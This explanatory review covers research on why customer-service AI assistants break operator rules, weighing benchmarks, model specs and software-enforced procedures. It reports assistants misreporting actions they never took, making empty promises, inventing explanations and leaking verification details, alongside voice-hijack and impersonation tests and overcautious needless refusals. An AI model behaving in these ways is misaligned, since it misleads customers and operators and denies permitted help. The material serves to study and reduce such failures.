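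Meyer and colleagues ran 11 voice systems through all the scenarios three times, making 3,300 calls in total. The systems completed between 43% and 71% of them. They were good at resisting open attempts to get round the rules. They passed all 33 calls in which a caller claimed to be a branch manager and asked to skip verification, and 32 of the 33 in which a caller spoke instructions meant to hijack the model.

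The systems were much worse at withholding information when they refused a request. When callers probed to find out which of their details had been wrong, only 13 of 33 calls passed. An assistant that answers "the address doesn't match" has refused to touch the account, but it has also told a fraudster which detail to correct before calling again. A final database check would not detect that disclosure.

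Riley's procedure also requires it to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, one call in 33 passed. The assistants gave in to a customer in a hurry, even though most had withstood callers trying to deceive them. The judge's explanations also included at least 27 cases in which an assistant's claims did not match its actions. In one, the assistant told the caller it had cancelled a pending replacement and ordered a new card, when it had only ordered the card.

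Many of the systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, so the completion rates understate what an operator could get today. Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human ones. The difference between how well the systems resisted trickery and how well they followed procedures is more informative than their ranking.

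### Changing the customer and keeping the request

A single brief tests a model with only one kind of customer, but the same request can come from someone who accepts the first answer or someone who wants to discuss it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models, including several of the strongest available, cope with such differences. The customer-service part has 132 tasks. Each model handled every task three times with a neutral simulated customer and once with each of eight other customers, for 1,452 conversations per model. One of the eight doubts their own memory, another gives up as soon as the assistant refuses, and another wants to know the reason for every outcome.

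The grading is stricter than in τ-bench. To pass, the assistant must reach the decision the policy requires, make every prescribed look-up before deciding, take actions that match the decision, and end the case properly by closing it or escalating it to a manager. Fixed rules assign the score, and an LLM judge that graded the same conversations as a cross-check agreed with the rules in roughly 90% to 99% of them, depending on the model.

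Scores range from 22.66% for MiniMax M3, which ran with reasoning switched off, to 94.15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.74% and GPT-6 Astra 82.71%. Muse Glimmer 30B scored 35.54%, largely because it kept announcing look-ups in prose without the text marker that triggers them. This is a failure under the test's conventions, but the model might do better with an ordinary tool interface, which Deng and colleagues did not try.

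In the main comparison of 14 models, 12 reached the correct decision in 91% to 97% of conversations, so most of the differences in score came from how well they followed the procedure. In 67% of the 3,564 cases where a model decided correctly but did not follow the procedure, it never made a required look-up, and in 27% it did so only after the decision. The missing step was usually one that could not have changed the answer. For example, when a customer asks to add something to an existing order, the assistant must look up four things before it may refuse, although the shipping status alone is enough to decide. Most models found that the order had shipped, refused, and recorded the customer's membership tier afterwards. They very rarely skipped checks that the decision depended on, such as the identity check.

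Whether a skipped look-up matters depends on why the rule exists. If the operator needs the membership tier for its records, the assistant has left work undone. If the look-up is left over from an old form, the assistant has broken a rule but the customer has lost nothing. Both breaches lower the score equally, which is right if the aim is to measure obedience, but an operator should know which kind is lowering it.

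The type of customer had little effect on the assistant's decision but a large effect on how the conversation ended. The share of conversations that failed only because of their ending was 1.3% with neutral customers, 9.0% with customers who wanted reasons, and 7.7% with customers who gave up early. Some policies require the assistant to take a callback number and notify a manager after a refusal, but customers who give up early say "never mind" before it can do either. On tasks with these policies, completion fell from 71.6% with neutral customers to 47.7% with customers who gave up early. Asking for the number in the same message as the refusal would avoid much of the problem.

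Customers who ask for reasons make tasks harder to complete by staying in the conversation. GPT-6 Astra completed 125 of 132 tasks (94.70%) with self-doubting customers and 95 of the same 132 (71.97%) with customers who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues chose this contrast because it was large. Asking for reasons lowered completion by an average of 7.5 percentage points across the main group of models, compared with a neutral customer.

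An assistant can make the correct decision and still fail the task. In one case, a company has removed a service from a customer's account by mistake, and the policy requires the assistant to reinstate it and close the case. After the assistant reinstates the service, the customer asks why it disappeared, but the records show only that the removal was an error. Of the 20 models, 17 failed because they handed the customer to a manager, although the policy provides no handoff for an approved request. Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B closed the case, but Gemini 3.8 Flash also gave the customer an explanation that the records did not support.

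Under the grading rules, a model could pass after inventing a reason and fail after admitting that it did not know and offering to transfer the customer to a manager. The best response was to tell the customer that the service had been removed by mistake and was now restored, and that the records showed no other cause. Escalating wasted a manager's time, but many operators would prefer an unnecessary handoff to a false statement.

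Deng and colleagues also scored whether the assistant met the needs that each customer expressed. The 20 models completed the most tasks with self-doubting customers but scored lowest on meeting their needs, at 37.13 out of 100. These customers asked the assistant to check a fact against the record, but the assistants tended to accept the customer's own correction and move on. Across the main group, assistants completed the task without meeting the customer's critical need in 2,720 of 9,683 conversations, and met the need but failed the task in 1,407.

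Each model had only one conversation per task with each type of simulated customer, so small differences between models mean little. The simulated customers were also faulty, and an audit classified 14.4% of the conversations with one type, which asks several questions at once, as invalid.

### Do better models close the gap?

If the model is the main problem, a better one should reduce every kind of failure without any change to the rules. Good evidence suggests that models matter a great deal. The top score on the bank's 698 documents has doubled since March 2026, and the best models now pass more than four-fifths of the valid airline tasks. VAmoS Bench allows a rough comparison of the effects of the model and the software that connects it to the telephone. Three systems with the same language model, the same prompt and nearly the same speech components, but different connecting software,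 scored within 1.7 percentage points of one another. When Meyer and colleagues replaced all the models in one of these systems and kept its connecting software, completion fell from 71% to 43%, partly because some calls never connected. This comparison does not test software that carries out steps of the procedure itself, which engineers at Nubank recommend.

The results from PersonaChatBench are harder to reconcile with steady progress. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model made the correct decision, the share in which it completed the whole task, and the number that failed for each reason.

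| Model | Correct decision | Task completed | Wrong decision | Procedure not followed | Wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 89.9% | 66 | 43 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 88.9% | 58 | 49 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% | 82.7% | 41 | 99 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.2% | 92.6% | 55 | 29 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 94.1% | 39 | 20 | 26 |

Google's and OpenAI's models both made fewer wrong decisions with each new version. Google's newer model also completed slightly more tasks, but OpenAI's completed fewer, because lapses in procedure more than doubled and wrong endings nearly tripled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 in the study's health, coding, mathematics and finance tasks, and it scored highest of all 20 models on meeting customers' needs. Deng and colleagues received scores but no transcripts for these three OpenAI models,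 so they could not examine what had changed. One possible explanation is that a model more inclined to satisfy customers will offer a manager when it cannot answer a question, regardless of the policy.

On these tasks, an operator that upgraded from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra because of its general ability would have got better judgement but worse compliance. So not every kind of failure shrinks with each generation, even with simulated customers, who tend to be easier than real ones. The results still support the narrower claim that newer models more often work out what the policy requires. Many of the remaining failures are skipped steps that a hurried human agent might also miss, such as looking up a membership tier that cannot affect the answer. An operator could prevent that failure by having its software do the look-up at the start of every conversation, or by deleting the rule.

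## Why models break rules they have been given

Models skip steps and grant forbidden refunds even when the system prompt plainly states the rule. Researchers have traced these breaches to several causes, which need different remedies. For example, a stronger model may handle a long list of rules better, but it may still promise to call a customer back if the airline hasn't specified in its instructions that it can't make such calls.

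### Many rules at once

Suppose the invented airline's policy grows from six rules to 20, and the assistant follows each rule in 99% of conversations. If the failures are independent, it follows all 20 in about 82% of conversations (0.99^20) and breaks at least one rule in almost one in five. With 50 such rules, it would follow all of them in only about 60% of conversations.

Breaches of real rules are not independent, because one mistake can cause several. An assistant that opens the wrong booking may get the ticket type, the cancellation and the amount wrong for the same customer. Rules also compete, so a model that favours one may break another. For example, rule 6 requires brevity, while rule 4 requires the assistant to state the amount and wait for consent. Many rules also apply only occasionally, such as rule 3, which applies when the airline has cancelled a flight.

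If each of 20 rules is broken in 1% of conversations, the share of conversations with no breach must be between 80% and 99%. It is 80% if no two rules are ever broken in the same conversation, and 99% if all 20 are always broken together. If the breaches are independent, it is about 82%, which is close to the worst case.

Some evidence suggests that failures cluster in the same replies. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 500 system prompts based on real ones, with five user messages for each. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, checked every reply against a human-written checklist. In its own replies, GPT-4o satisfied 87.1% of the individual constraints, the highest share of any model. An average of 2.4 constraints applied to each message, so if failures were independent, roughly 72% of its replies would have satisfied every constraint. The actual share was 76.4%.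 For the weaker GPT-3.5, the same rough calculation gives 32%, compared with an actual share of 43%.

The calculation for 20 rules also assumes that adding a rule does not make the others harder to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) examines this with an artificial task, in which a model copies out a text of random words and replaces some of them according to a list of rules. Most tests that lengthen the list also change which rules they check, so they cannot isolate the effect of the list's length. This study sets the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words to replace separately, and estimates how much of the decline in accuracy comes from the number of rules alone. The estimate assumes that these effects add up, and the task is very different from customer service work such as handling refunds.

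A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), also counts the words a model changes even though no rule covers them. The airline's assistant would make the same kind of error if it told a customer who wanted to change a meal that the 24-hour limit had passed. An operator will miss this error if it checks only whether the assistant applies its rules when it should.

Average scores can make long lists of rules look easier to follow than they are. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models wrote short essays, each with 10 to 160 rules to follow. Every list included the same five demanding rules, and the rest required or banned certain words. The demanding rules made up half of the shortest list but only 3% of the longest, so the average rule became easier as the list grew. The main measure was therefore the share of essays that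 followed every rule.

### Exceptions and changes of mind

Rule 2 denies refunds on basic tickets after 24 hours, but rule 3 makes an exception for flights the airline has cancelled. An assistant that applies rule 2 without considering rule 3 will refuse Petra a refund while appearing to follow the policy carefully.

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) found this error in real business procedures. Researchers at Meituan, a Chinese services company, and Nanjing University built 397 tasks from 23 kinds of work that Meituan's departments had given to language models, such as taking restaurant bookings and answering food-delivery customers. Where a procedure gave step 9 priority over step 3 whenever both applied, models often followed step 3, the more general rule. In procedures with many successive steps, they also skipped ahead because they wrongly concluded that the conversation had already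 met an earlier condition.

Models also failed to notice when customers changed their minds. In one conversation, a customer threatened to file a complaint but eventually let the matter go, and the models still treated the complaint as active. At the airline, Petra might ask for a refund, then hear about an evening flight and decide to take that instead. An assistant that acts on her first request would refund a ticket she now wants to use. Other transcripts were messy. In one, the customer was driving, and models failed to pick out a plain "yes" among the car's navigation prompts.

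The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on, got 132 of the 397 tasks fully right. The published count of answers that were in the right format but wrong is 268, which brings the total to 400, three more than the number of tasks. Of the wrong answers, 177 took a wrong path through the procedure, 166 misread the conversation and 60 contained a miscalculation, with some making more than one kind of error. These scores are a poor guide to how often a live assistant fails, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose cases that had given the departments trouble, left some illogical sequences in the procedures, and tested models from 2025.

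Their follow-up experiments are more useful because they show what made the tasks hard. For each kind of error, the researchers simplified one scenario in stages. They first kept the whole procedure but asked only about the rule that had caused trouble. On a task about clarifying bulk orders, accuracy rose sharply with this change and hardly rose further when they removed the rest of the procedure. The models could evidently find and understand the rule in a long document, but they often failed when they had to apply it alongside many others.

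Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4 judged how long customers had waited for a reply with 40% accuracy in the full task and 90% when the researchers asked the question directly. The three best models, though, reached only about 70% on a scenario that required them to recognise sarcasm, even with no procedure to follow. An operator can therefore reduce some errors by giving the model fewer decisions at a time, but that won't help an assistant that mistakes sarcasm for agreement.

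### Long conversations

Rule 1 requires a matching date of birth before the assistant discusses a booking. Suppose Petra passes the check, sorts out her refund and, eight messages later, asks about her brother's flight. The rule applies again, but it is now far back in the text, and the conversation since has been friendly and uneventful.

SysBench distinguishes three problems that can look alike. A model may break a constraint in a single reply, obey a user who contradicts the system prompt, or become less reliable as the conversation continues. To measure the third, Qin and colleagues counted how many conversations were still free of breaches after each reply. When later messages depended on earlier ones, GPT-4o followed every constraint in its first reply in 84.8% of conversations, but in all five replies in only 33.7%.

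Much of this apparent decay comes from having five chances to fail. In conversations with no breach so far, GPT-4o got through the next message 78% to 82% of the time, with no steady decline from the second message to the fifth. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 74% on the second message to 59% on the fifth. Later messages may have been harder, but both models faced the same ones. An operator that sees more breaches in long conversations should calculate this rate before concluding that the model gets worse as conversations go on. A model that fails at a constant rate needs to make fewer errors per reply, and reminders later in the conversation may not help.

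A model's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because its earlier replies are part of its input. When Qin and colleagues replaced those replies with correct ones, later replies improved, especially where messages depended on one another. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input, in three openly available models. The system prompt's share shrank as the conversation grew, and models that gave it more attention tended to comply better. This correlation doesn't establish that declining attention causes models to break rules.

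All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Tests from 2026 use newer models and often much longer conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) contains 209 tasks in Chinese, each with 12 to 76 turns, and separately scores six abilities, including remembering a constraint, combining several constraints and holding back from an action. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results among 22 model configurations, but different models led on different abilities. An airline that mainly needs its assistant to hold back from issuing refunds could choose badly if it relied on the overall ranking.

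Even the newest models break more rules over a conversation than in one reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests general conduct, such as avoiding flattery, rather than an operator's rules. Grok 4.7 had the fewest violations of the 16 models tested on whole conversations, but it still failed at least one check in 39% of them, compared with 32% of opening messages. All 15 models tested both ways did worse over conversations, partly because there were more replies in which to fail. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening messages to 11th over conversations, mainly because it flattered users and spoke as if it were human far more often in the longer test. The later Claude Opus 5.5 largely closed this gap.

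A model can break a rule it was given earlier even when it can still state the rule. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports evidence of this from a task in which models developed ideas over several turns under fixed constraints. After each turn, the experimenters checked whether the model could still state the constraints, and it almost always could. Yet when the prompts put the model under pressure, the share of runs in which Gemini Flash-Lite broke constraints it could still recall rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share never exceeded 21.1%. Without the pressure, neither model showed a sudden drop in compliance.

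Each of these conditions had only 38 runs, and the task was developing ideas, not customer service. Still, the result casts doubt on the common remedy of repeating the rule more often in the prompt. Flash-Lite followed the requests in the latest messages over the constraints, even though it did not need reminding of them. Most of this happened at the second turn, long before the conversation's length could have been the problem.

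### When the customer and the operator disagree

Colm wants a refund that rule 2 forbids. After the first refusal, he writes that his mother is in hospital and asks the airline to make an exception. The assistant now has conflicting instructions from the operator and the customer.

Developers of language models try to settle such conflicts in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application, then those of the user. Defaults that context alone can override rank below these. The airline's policy counts as a developer's instruction, so it outranks Colm's request. Results from tools and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. If the assistant had mistakenly promised Colm a refund, the promise would not entitle it to issue the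 refund, although the airline might still be liable for the promise, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, reorganising it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within the developers' constraints, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

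Other leading developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*). Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. An operator that changes supplier but keeps the same policy may therefore see different behaviour in cases the policy doesn't cover.

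OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to be less competitive, but competition does little to help Colm, who has already paid for his ticket.

A ranking also doesn't settle every disagreement. If a customer writes that the airline cancelled a flight, that is a factual claim, and the assistant has to check the record rather than ask who outranks whom. A ranking doesn't explain what a vague rule means either. The airline moved Ines's flight by nine hours, and whether she is entitled to a refund depends on what counts as a cancellation. The updated Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, and it applies both warnings to developers' instructions. By handing Ines to a human agent, the assistant can avoid both refusing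 automatically, which would be too literal, and giving a refund based on a guess about the airline's intentions.

Publishing a ranking does not ensure that models follow it. Most models in SysBench did worse when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt. GPT-4o's rate of fully compliant replies fell from 77.8% to 71.4%, and that of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, fell from 48.3% to 28.4%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate barely changed, and GPT-3.5's rose from 41.9% to 47.7%. When Qin and colleagues moved the text of the system prompt into a user's message, three open models paid almost the same attention to it. The label marking text as the operator's therefore seems to have had little effect by itself, and the researchers conclude that models learn to give system prompts priority mainly from their training data.

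OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Training can lag behind the spec or accidentally teach the opposite, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reason. For example, if only obviously dishonest customers asked for forbidden refunds in training, a model might learn to refuse dishonest people rather than forbidden refunds. It would then grant Colm a forbidden refund because he is telling the truth.

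A request for an exception usually comes from an honest person with a good reason, and models trained to be helpful may give in for that reason. That would fit the results of VAmoS Bench, in which voice assistants resisted people who tried to trick them but gave in to customers in a hurry. Such models have to learn that a good reason does not by itself change the policy.

The airline's policy does not mention illness, and rule 5 allows a handoff only when a request falls outside the rules. It is unclear whether a plea for compassion does, since rule 2 could be read as covering it. The assistant therefore has to choose between refusing Colm, whose mother is ill, and making up a policy. The airline could make this easier by writing down whether it makes such exceptions and who can approve them. The assistant could then give Colm a definite answer or pass him to someone who can approve an exception.

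### Promises the assistant cannot keep

If Petra asks whether someone could ring her tonight about her refund, a human agent would know whether the airline makes such calls. A model has only its training and its input to go on. It has learned from many conversations in which people promise to call back, and the operator's software usually gives it a list of tools but no information about whether it will run again after the customer leaves.

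*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) measured how often this leads to false promises. It defines a promise as empty if neither the assistant's tools nor the surrounding software could carry it out. The assistant may have no tool for the action, may not be running when the action is due, or may be promising that a colleague it cannot instruct will act. A related failure is claiming to have done something, such as setting a reminder or messaging the team, without making a tool call. An assistant can also make a promise it could keep, but never make the tool call needed to keep it.

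The test consists of 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder, a callback or a summary the next morning. In the simplest set-up, four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had no tools and no information about their situation. They failed in 45.9% of their replies, making empty promises in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have completed an action in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, they explained that they couldn't do what the user asked, so they could give the right answer but didn't do so consistently.

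That headline rate overstates how often replies would fail in most customer service. It comes from a general-purpose assistant, and about half of the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote to fill gaps in real data. On 26 requests from a customer-support collection, 12.0% of replies failed. Requests to remember something for next time had the highest failure rate, at 82.0%. The program that graded the replies was also stricter than the people who checked it, but even if every such disagreement were a false alarm, the overall rate would be at least 31.5%.

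Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to add a few facts about the environment to the system prompt, for example that the model runs only when the user writes and cannot contact anyone. The second, a "capability card", added instructions never to promise an action without first making the right tool call, and otherwise to tell the user plainly that the action is impossible. The third left the prompt unchanged, but a program checked each finished reply and made the model rewrite any that contained a false promise. The table compares the remedies' effects on the four small models, first without tools and then with a tool for scheduling later actions. Needless refusals are replies that turn down a request the assistant could have met.

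| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | n/a |
| Facts about the environment | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Stating the facts took only a few sentences and almost halved the failures when the assistant could do nothing. It made no difference when the assistant had a scheduler, because telling a model that it will stop running does not prompt it to use the scheduler. The card worked better but made the models too cautious, so they turned down reminders they could have set.

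Checking and rewriting replies looks best, but the comparison favours this method because the same program flagged the bad replies and graded the final ones. Rewriting also makes a reply honest without making it more useful. If the assistant promises Petra a callback but fails to create the ticket, the rewritten message tells her that no call is coming, even though the airline could have arranged one. Nubank's engineers instead favour enforcing rules in the software that carries out the actions.

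A much stronger model largely avoided the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies in the plainest set-up, and in 1.7% once the prompt included the facts. In 5,860 replies, it never reported an action it had not taken. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and it left only 1.2% of its promises without the necessary tool call. The same model also judged every reply, so it graded its own, and it ran with some reasoning while the small models had none. Even so, the difference is too large for either to explain easily. Operators that use small models to save money have the most to gain from describing the environment properly.

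### What better models fix and what operators must decide

Tripathi and colleagues at the vendor Yellow.ai provide the clearest comparison of models on companies' own instructions. They had 13 models each answer 600 questions from business users, under five sets of instructions for roles such as IT support. Violations ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about 1.1 to 2.2 per question. Switching on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its violations by 9%.

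Compliance depended on more than knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini both answered 86% of the questions correctly, but Sonnet had 731 violations and GPT-4.1 mini had 1,077. Sonnet was also the judge, so its third place is somewhat suspect. Tripathi and colleagues say they could not isolate a single mechanism behind the failures.

Some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable. The instructions for the IT support role prescribe the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for any request outside its scope, but the general prompt around those instructions prescribes a differently worded apology. The role also requires every response to contain an acknowledgement, an answer and a follow-up question, and neither apology contains all three. No model can follow all of these instructions at once. The judge was told to ignore rules that did not apply, so it may not have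 counted some of these cases as failures, but the totals do not show how many.

Several of the failures in this section are clearly less common in better models, which follow more rules at once, follow them more reliably in long conversations and under pressure, and make fewer empty promises. Models that reason before they answer also handled Meituan's branching procedures better. The operator can also reduce these failures by deleting unnecessary rules and splitting up complicated decisions, but it can reasonably expect the next model to do better too.

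Even a stronger model cannot find the right answer to contradictory rules about apologies, an undefined cancellation or a policy that does not mention illness, because the text does not contain it. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own rules, arguing that intelligence can often replace detailed instructions where success can be tested objectively, as in mathematics, but cannot determine which trade-offs people ought to make. Whether the airline gives refunds for a nine-hour delay is a commercial decision. Stronger models only partly solve the problem of missing facts. They will more often admit that they cannot arrange a callback, but only the airline knows whether anyone is on duty tonight to make one.

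An operator can sort its own failures in the same way without special tools, by giving two experienced human agents the system prompt and a sample of failed conversations and asking each separately what the assistant should have done. A better model may help if the agents agree on an answer and the assistant did something else, but if the agents disagree, the operator needs to rewrite the rule.

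## Whether procedures enforced in software restore compliance

A model can fail to follow even clear rules if it loses track of the current step, so an operator has to decide how much of a procedure to leave to the model. In static prompting, the operator puts the whole procedure in the system prompt, and the model determines the next step. In dynamic prompting, a program tracks the current step and gives the model only the instructions and tools for that step. Comparing the two designs tests whether a weaker model in a well-built system can outperform a stronger one.

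### One refund under two designs

With a static prompt, the invented airline's assistant starts with all six rules and every tool. When Petra writes that her flight has been cancelled, the model has to work out the whole sequence of steps, from checking her identity to getting her final confirmation. The refund tool is available throughout, so only the model's judgement stops it from issuing the refund too early.

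With a dynamic prompt, the program first gives the model only the identity check and the booking lookup tool. The model words its own request for the details, and the program moves on once the date of birth matches. The record shows that the airline cancelled the flight, so the program selects rule 3 without involving the model. It then instructs the model to offer Petra 140 euros and ask for her consent, and provides the refund tool only after she agrees. Colm's flight is running, so the program never provides the refund tool in his conversation.

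A program can compare two dates of birth, but it needs a model to judge whether "fine, whatever" means yes. *StateGate* (2026) criticises frameworks that control the order of steps but rely on the model to report when a step is complete. If the model wrongly reports that the customer agreed, the software still allows the refund. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a checklist that the model reads and may override from a record of progress that software enforces. Studies of "structure" that appear to test the same idea therefore often test different amounts of control.

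### A smaller model with more structure

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs directly, using a test called JourneyBench. The paper comes from Observe.AI, which runs assistants for contact centres. Each procedure in the test is a flow chart of tasks, and the results of tool calls determine which task comes next. A language model drafted ten procedures, and five contact-centre workers reviewed each one. Four passed every check with all five reviewers, and the test uses three of those four, covering online retail, loan applications and telecoms. GPT-4o played the customer in 703 conversations, including some in which a tool failed or the customer could not supply a required detail.

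If the assistant makes exactly the prescribed tool calls in the prescribed order, the conversation's score is the fraction of required details it supplied correctly. Otherwise the score is zero. The User Journey Coverage Score is the average over all conversations. Suppose a refund requires three calls, including an identity check, with five details in total. An assistant that makes the three calls in order but gets one detail wrong scores 0.8. It scores zero if it skips the identity check or makes an extra call, even if that call was a sensible retry of a tool that had failed.

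Dynamic prompting raised GPT-4o's score from 0.564 to 0.717 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's from 0.437 to 0.649. The smaller model with dynamic prompting therefore outscored the larger one without it, as the system explanation predicts.

| Conversation | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o mini, static | GPT-4o mini, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
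| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| A detail is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

When everything worked, structure made no difference to either model, and GPT-4o stayed well ahead. The gain came from conversations in which the assistant should have stopped. With a static prompt, assistants often went on to the next step after a failed call or without a detail they needed. A demonstration in which everything works would not show this advantage. The smaller model's win also depends on how often faults occur, and Balaji and colleagues built the faulty conversations systematically from the sound ones but did not match their frequency to live traffic.

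All four models in the study date from 2024. Structure raised the score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the weaker models, from 0.234 to 0.504 even when everything worked. A current model might need much less help.

### Newer models give two answers

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and got the opposite result. For each design, they simulated 200 conversations about travel booking, 200 about Zoom technical support and 200 about insurance claims. An LLM judge scored how well the assistant completed the procedure, and a score of 3 or less out of 5 counted as a failure. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the assistant failed in 11.5% of travel conversations, 0.5% of Zoom conversations and 5% of insurance conversations. When a program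 fed the model one step at a time, the failure rates were 24%, 9% and 17%. A second LLM judge, from another developer, also preferred the single prompt on task success, accuracy and consistency.

Dennis and colleagues think a model that sees one step at a time loses track of the whole conversation. This is plausible, but the travel conversation they use as an example is weak evidence. They blame the step-by-step design for treating 2,600 euros as the total budget for four people, although the customer had not said the budget was per person.

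The program in this study also enforced very little. At each fork in the procedure, it asked the model which branch to take, whereas JourneyBench's program computed the branch from the result of a tool call. The assistants had no tools, so the program had no actions, such as refunds, to block. The study is good evidence against dividing a conversation into steps and letting a model choose between them. It doesn't test whether code should check a refund before the model can issue it, and Dennis and colleagues say that assistants with tools may benefit from more structure.

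Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, tested a design with tools. They converted the policies of τ²-bench into flowcharts and added a second model that checks the conversation each time the customer writes. This model works out how far each request has progressed and sends the assistant a message about the first incomplete step. Software stores this progress between messages. It also blocks the assistant's first attempt to change a record before the necessary steps are complete, but the assistant can get through by immediately repeating the attempt.

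With GPT-5.4 in both roles, average pass^4 across the airline, retail and telecom tasks rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The table gives pass^4 for each version, measured on smaller sets of 40 tasks for retail and telecom.

| Design | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Flow chart added to the assistant's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
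| Second model checks against the written policy | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Second model checks against the flow chart | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

Giving the assistant the flow chart to read did little for airline and telecom tasks and made retail worse. A second model without the flow chart helped only slightly, so the gain did not come just from having another model read the conversation. The gain required both the chart and something outside the assistant to track the current step. Telecom benefited most, probably because more than half of its policy requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% for airline and retail. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

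These results fit with those of Dennis and colleagues better than the papers' titles suggest. Dennis and colleagues hid most of the procedure from the model, while Kang and colleagues kept an ordinary assistant and added reminders and a check. Together, the studies suggest that a recent model does best when it is given the whole procedure and something else keeps track of progress.

The full design did not make up for a weaker model, though. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.72 with no help, higher than GPT-5.4 with the full design. Adding the design raised Claude's score to 0.78, but so did a simpler check that looked only at attempted changes. The second model also costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is high compared with the $0.99 that Intercom charges per resolution.

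Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which uses fixed code to check each attempted change against the airline's policy. Of the methods in the study, it came closest to making violations impossible. On single attempts, it raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the assistant had to refuse, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the assistant had to make a permitted change. At the invented airline, such code would stop nearly every refund like Colm's, but also many like Petra's.

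### Separating decisions from wording at Airbnb

All of this evidence comes from simulated customers, but Airbnb has tested a related change on real ones. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced an assistant that handles millions of support conversations a month. In the old version, one large model read material the software had gathered, decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new version, a large model makes the decisions and a smaller one writes the message. The large model must make a separate tool call to select a booking, offer an action such as a cancellation, or hand off to a human agent, and the software checks each call. The smaller model cannot add an action or start a handoff.

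This gives the model more freedom than dynamic prompting does, because the deciding model still chooses its next step. Airbnb's engineers ran the versions from before and after the split on the same past messages. Replies offering an action that did not exist fell from 2.14% of the total to zero, because the software blocks them. When the assistant picked out a booking, it was right 89.1% of the time, up from 8.3%, but it found slightly fewer of the bookings it should have.

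The A/B test covered about 1,330 customers per version. Hard escalations, replies that send a customer to a human agent at the customer's request, fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of all replies. Soft escalations, which only offer a human agent, fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The rate of actual handoffs barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Zhao and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the new assistant was not keeping people from help they needed. It also means the large fall in escalation messages saved human agents little work. Since the escalation figures are shares of replies, they could have fallen just because conversations grew longer.

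In a later comparison of about 139,000 sessions per version, the share solved without a human agent rose by roughly 1.8 percentage points. Airbnb changed the prompts, the models' training and the computing set-up at the same time, so Zhao and colleagues do not credit all of the improvement to the new structure.

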